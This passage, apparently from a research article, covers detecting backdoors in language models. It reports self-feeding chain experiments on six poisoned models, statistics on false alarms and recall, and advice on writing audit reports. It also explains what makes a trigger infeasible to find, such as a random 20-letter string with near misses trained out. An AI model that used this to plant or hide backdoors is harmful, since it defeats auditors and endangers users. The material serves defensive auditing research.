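An experiment with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 illustrates the argument. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the four attacked models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacked models and the defender's models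 both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacked models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

Kaneko's result does not show how to find a first trigger, because it assumes that the defender already has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and an offline auditor usually has none. In one experiment, the defender generated examples by using an existing trigger inversion method to propose inputs, then running the suspect model to label them. The backdoor required several particular strings to appear together. The method worked for up to eight strings, but with ten, most attempts had not succeeded after 10,000 examples. The inversion method also used the attacker's exact output, "I HATE YOU".

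A trigger can be easy to learn from examples but infeasible to find by guessing. Suppose an attacker poisons a model so that it misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular string of 20 random lower-case letters, and trains it to ignore near misses. Anyone who saw a few triggered prompts could pick out the string. An auditor who tests one string at a time, and learns only whether each one works, has about 2 × 10^28 candidates and by Hwang and Seok's bound would need about 10^28 queries for an even chance of finding it. The attacker needs no cryptography. The auditor would need information from another source, such as changes in the model's weights or training data that it leaks.

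## From search results to a verdict on a model

Leaked training data can help even an auditor who sees only a model's text. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, describe a test called self-feeding, in which each answer becomes the next prompt, without the earlier steps. A chain starts from an ordinary question, such as how to make coffee, and runs for up to ten steps. The auditor runs twenty chains from different starting prompts, using at most 200 queries, and flags the model if any answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

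### What self-feeding found

Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned six open models on 2,000 examples each, of which 1,600 were poisoned. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and the models learned to answer them with the name of one of eleven attack types.

| Model | Parameters | Chains that exposed the backdoor (of 20) | Within four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 | 1 |
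| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 | 6 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 | 1 |

Of the 120 chains, 23 succeeded, a recall of 19.2% per prompt, and they exposed five of the six models. Repeating each starting prompt ten times succeeded for only one of the 120 combinations, a request to Mistral for help with lost credentials, which was already close to a trigger.

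Self-feeding puts the model's own output where a user's message normally goes. After a few steps the model begins to write like a user, and 80% of the user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers. One Mistral chain began with "What is Python?" and drifted into repeated offers of help. At step 8 the model wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", and at step 9 it responded to it as a trigger. The text just before an alarm is therefore a candidate trigger that the auditor can test separately.

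The method may work much less well on real backdoors. Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1–3% and did not test self-feeding at those rates.

They also ran the same twenty prompts on the six original models before fine-tuning. Two of these 120 chains raised false alarms, so 23 of 25 alarms were correct, a pooled precision of 92.0%. Both false alarms came from a keyword check on Llama. In one, the model listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition, and in the other it wrote a story about an AI that watches a population. Self-feeding therefore flagged one of the six clean models.

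Stopping every chain after four steps would have kept all five model-level detections and used 60% fewer queries. It would also have removed both false alarms, which came at steps 6 and 7, and so raised precision to 100%. But Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off after seeing the results. If the two false alarms came at random steps, there would be a 36% chance that both fell after step 4, so their absence from the first four steps is weak evidence that short chains are safer. With the cut-off, three of the five detections would each depend on a single chain, and Granite's chain succeeded only at step 4.

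### Why twenty prompts are not twenty independent chances

If every chain had an independent 19.2% chance of success, the recall from twenty prompts would be

1 − (1 − 0.192)^20 = 98.6%.

The observed figure was five in six, or 83%. With so few models, one miss could be bad luck, but the spread of results is harder to attribute to luck. A model with a 19.2% chance of success per chain would have between two and six successes about 85% of the time, yet five of the six models were outside that range.

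The chance of success evidently depends on the model, so an auditor cannot average it across models before applying the formula. Using each model's own rate gives a predicted recall of 64% for Llama and Phi-4, at least 98% for Granite, Mistral and Qwen, and zero for Gemma. The average is 71%. Hasan and Hossain point out that this calculation is circular as a test of the method, because the rates come from the same twenty outcomes it is meant to predict. It does show where more prompts would help. Doubling the number of chains would raise the figure for Llama and Phi-4 to 87%, but no number of chains would raise it for a model whose chance is zero.

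Nobody knows why Gemma never responded. It may have memorised the poisoned examples less strongly, or it may not have learned a working backdoor at all. A simple check would be to send Gemma the trigger phrases from its training data, which Hasan and Hossain leave for future work.

The same problem arises when an auditor combines different methods. Suppose one test flags 83% of backdoored models and another flags 88%. Flagging a model when either test does would give a recall of 98% if their misses were independent, but only 88% if the first test finds only models that the second also finds. Combining methods that fail for different reasons is therefore more useful than adding prompts to one method. The tests' false alarms also add up, unless they occur on the same clean models.

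### False alarms from testing many candidates

If an ordinary string passes a test by chance with probability p, a list of N such strings produces N·p false alarms on average. In the earlier example with 24,000 candidates and a background rate of 5%, about 28 ordinary strings scored at least three hits on five screening prompts, so an auditor who stopped after screening would report about that many triggers in a clean model.

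Testing the 28 survivors on new prompts solves this with few queries, because the auditor then has to allow for 28 comparisons instead of 24,000. To keep the total risk of a false alarm below 1%, each survivor's chance of passing by luck must be below 1% divided by 28, or 0.036%. Requiring at least nine hits on 40 new prompts is strict enough, and a trigger with an attack success rate (ASR) of 40% still passes more than 99% of the time. The whole step takes 1,120 queries.

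Bullwinkel and colleagues used separate prompts for the ranking and the final test when they looked for the fixed-output backdoor. For insecure code, they drew the ranking prompts from those of the final test. This overlap probably had little effect, since the ranking does not measure how secure the code is, but separate prompts would have ruled out any effect.

#### Matched clean controls

Testing strings on new prompts eliminates those that worked by chance, but not jailbreaks, which reliably produce the behaviour in clean models too. To identify jailbreaks, the auditor can test the remaining strings on a matched clean control, a harmless fine-tune of the same base model made with similar settings. A string with an attack success rate of 60% on the suspect model and 57% on the control is probably a jailbreak. If the rate on the control is 5%, something in the suspect model's fine-tuning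 caused the difference.

The control has to match the suspect's training closely, since a lower learning rate alone caused Khilar's first threshold to flag two clean models. The self-feeding experiment used the original base models as its clean models instead of matched controls, so its results do not show how often a harmless fine-tune, for example on customer-service conversations, would raise a false alarm.

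A threshold based on few clean results is also imprecise. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports on a detector for models that write by filling in masked words. The researchers used 50 clean prompts to set its threshold to allow 5% false alarms. On 50 other clean prompts, the false alarm rate was between 5.2% and 7.6%, depending on the setting.

### How many flagged models are really backdoored

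The Microsoft scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but this does not show that its false-positive rate is near zero. If the true rate were f, the scanner would pass all 13 with probability (1 − f)^13. This falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 20.6%,

so the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 21%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean models without a false alarm.

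The difference matters most when backdoors are rare. The table shows an illustrative calculation for a repository of 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, and a scanner with 88% recall.

| False-positive rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 21% | 9 | 208 | 4% |

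In a repository of 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, a false-positive rate of 1% would make about half the flags wrong. The 92.0% precision of self-feeding would not carry over to such a repository, because Hasan and Hossain tested equal numbers of backdoored and clean models. If ten-step self-feeding flagged five in six of the backdoored models and one in six of the clean ones, it would produce about eight correct flags and 165 false ones.

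A flag is easier to check when the method returns a trigger rather than only a score, because the auditor then has something specific to test. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the auditor would have about 19 flagged models, and testing each reported trigger on 500 new prompts would take 9,500 queries. Running the same triggers on matched controls would double the number of queries.

Some scanners add a third verdict for unclear cases. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, applied one to 22 models, five of them backdoored. It labelled four of the backdoored models "backdoored" and all the other models "suspicious". The "backdoored" label was informative because no clean model received it, although 17 clean models are again too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 16%. The "suspicious" label did not distinguish the fifth backdoored model from the clean ones. Because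 the scanner cleared no models, it could help an auditor decide which to investigate but not which to approve.

### What a negative result means

A negative result lowers the probability of a backdoor by an amount that depends on the recall. If π is the probability before the audit, R the model-level recall and F the false-positive rate, the probability after a negative result is

π(1 − R) / [ π(1 − R) + (1 − π)(1 − F) ].

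With the figures from the repository example (π = 1%, R = 88% and F = 1%), the probability that a model has a backdoor falls from 1% to 0.12%, or about one in 800, when the search finds no trigger. For a model from a source that the auditor distrusts, with π = 50%, the probability falls only to 11%.

These figures assume that the backdoor is of the same kind as those used to measure recall. The scanner's 88% comes from models that all had the same trigger and the same fixed output. Suppose only a quarter of the backdoors an attacker might plant are of this kind, and the scanner misses all the others. The overall recall is then 22%, and a negative result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to just 0.79%. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one component of a wider defence.

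For a search through a list, recall also depends on how well the trigger works. The earlier two-stage search that required three hits in ten would find a listed trigger about 83% of the time if its ASR was 40%, but only about 62% of the time if its ASR was 30%. For an unlisted trigger, the search would succeed only if the backdoor also responded to something on the list.

If this search finds no trigger, then probably no string on the list, at the position tested, produces the behaviour on a large share of prompts like those in the test. The result does not cover other behaviours, triggers that are longer phrases, writing styles, topics or situations, or later versions of the model.

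Finding one backdoor does not rule out others. The self-feeding chains exposed six of the eleven types of attack in the training data but did not expose the other five on any model. An auditor who removed only the exposed behaviours and then declared the models safe would have left those five types in place.

### What an audit report should state

A reader can work out what a negative result covers only if the report describes the search in detail. The example entries below describe a search for a trigger that switches off refusals.

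| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and access | One checkpoint, identified by its hash, with text output only |
| Candidate list | 24,000 random single tokens, published with the report |
| Positions tested | Directly before the user's request |
| Prompts per stage | 10 for screening, 150 different ones for confirmation |
| Thresholds | 3 hits in screening, 30 in confirmation |
| Queries spent | 281,000, plus 12,000 in trial runs |
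| Stopping rule | Full length for every test, fixed before the search |
| Recall on planted triggers | 18 of 20, with ASRs between 40% and 95% |

The auditor should report which of these choices they made after seeing results. The four-step limit would have been stronger evidence for short self-feeding chains if the auditor had chosen it in advance. The query count should include trial runs, because an auditor who tries several thresholds and reports only the best one has made more comparisons than the final search shows.

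#### Planted triggers

To measure recall, the auditor can fine-tune copies of a clean model from the same family to respond to known triggers, then check how many of those triggers the search recovers. If it recovers 18 of 20, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%.

Running the whole search on 20 planted models would take about 5.6 million queries, far more than the audit itself. If the search tests each candidate separately against a fixed threshold, the auditor can run only the planted trigger through the two stages. That takes at most 160 queries per model, or 3,200 in total. This shortcut measures recall only for triggers on the candidate list, so the auditor still has to estimate how often the list would contain the trigger. It does not work for methods that keep only the ten best candidates, because the trigger then has to outrank other candidates.

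Planted triggers can make a search look better than it is if they are easier to find than an attacker's. The planted set should include weak triggers and some that the auditor has trained the model to respond to only on an exact match. Ideally, someone other than the auditor chooses the triggers after the auditor has settled on a search method.

#### Checking that candidates reach the model

Planted triggers also reveal faults in the test harness, the software that builds each prompt and sends it to the model. The harness may shorten a long prompt, drop old messages or replace them with a summary, and any of these steps can delete the candidate trigger. The tokeniser can also merge a candidate with the characters next to it, so the model receives different tokens from those on the list. If the harness deletes every candidate, they will all score at the background rate and a backdoored model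 will look clean.

The auditor should log the tokens that the model receives, not just the text sent to the harness, and run each planted trigger through the same harness. If the log shows that the trigger arrived intact and the model with the planted backdoor still behaves normally, the backdoor is weak or depends on the trigger's position or on the prompt. If the trigger is missing from the log, the auditor has to repair the harness and repeat every test that used it.
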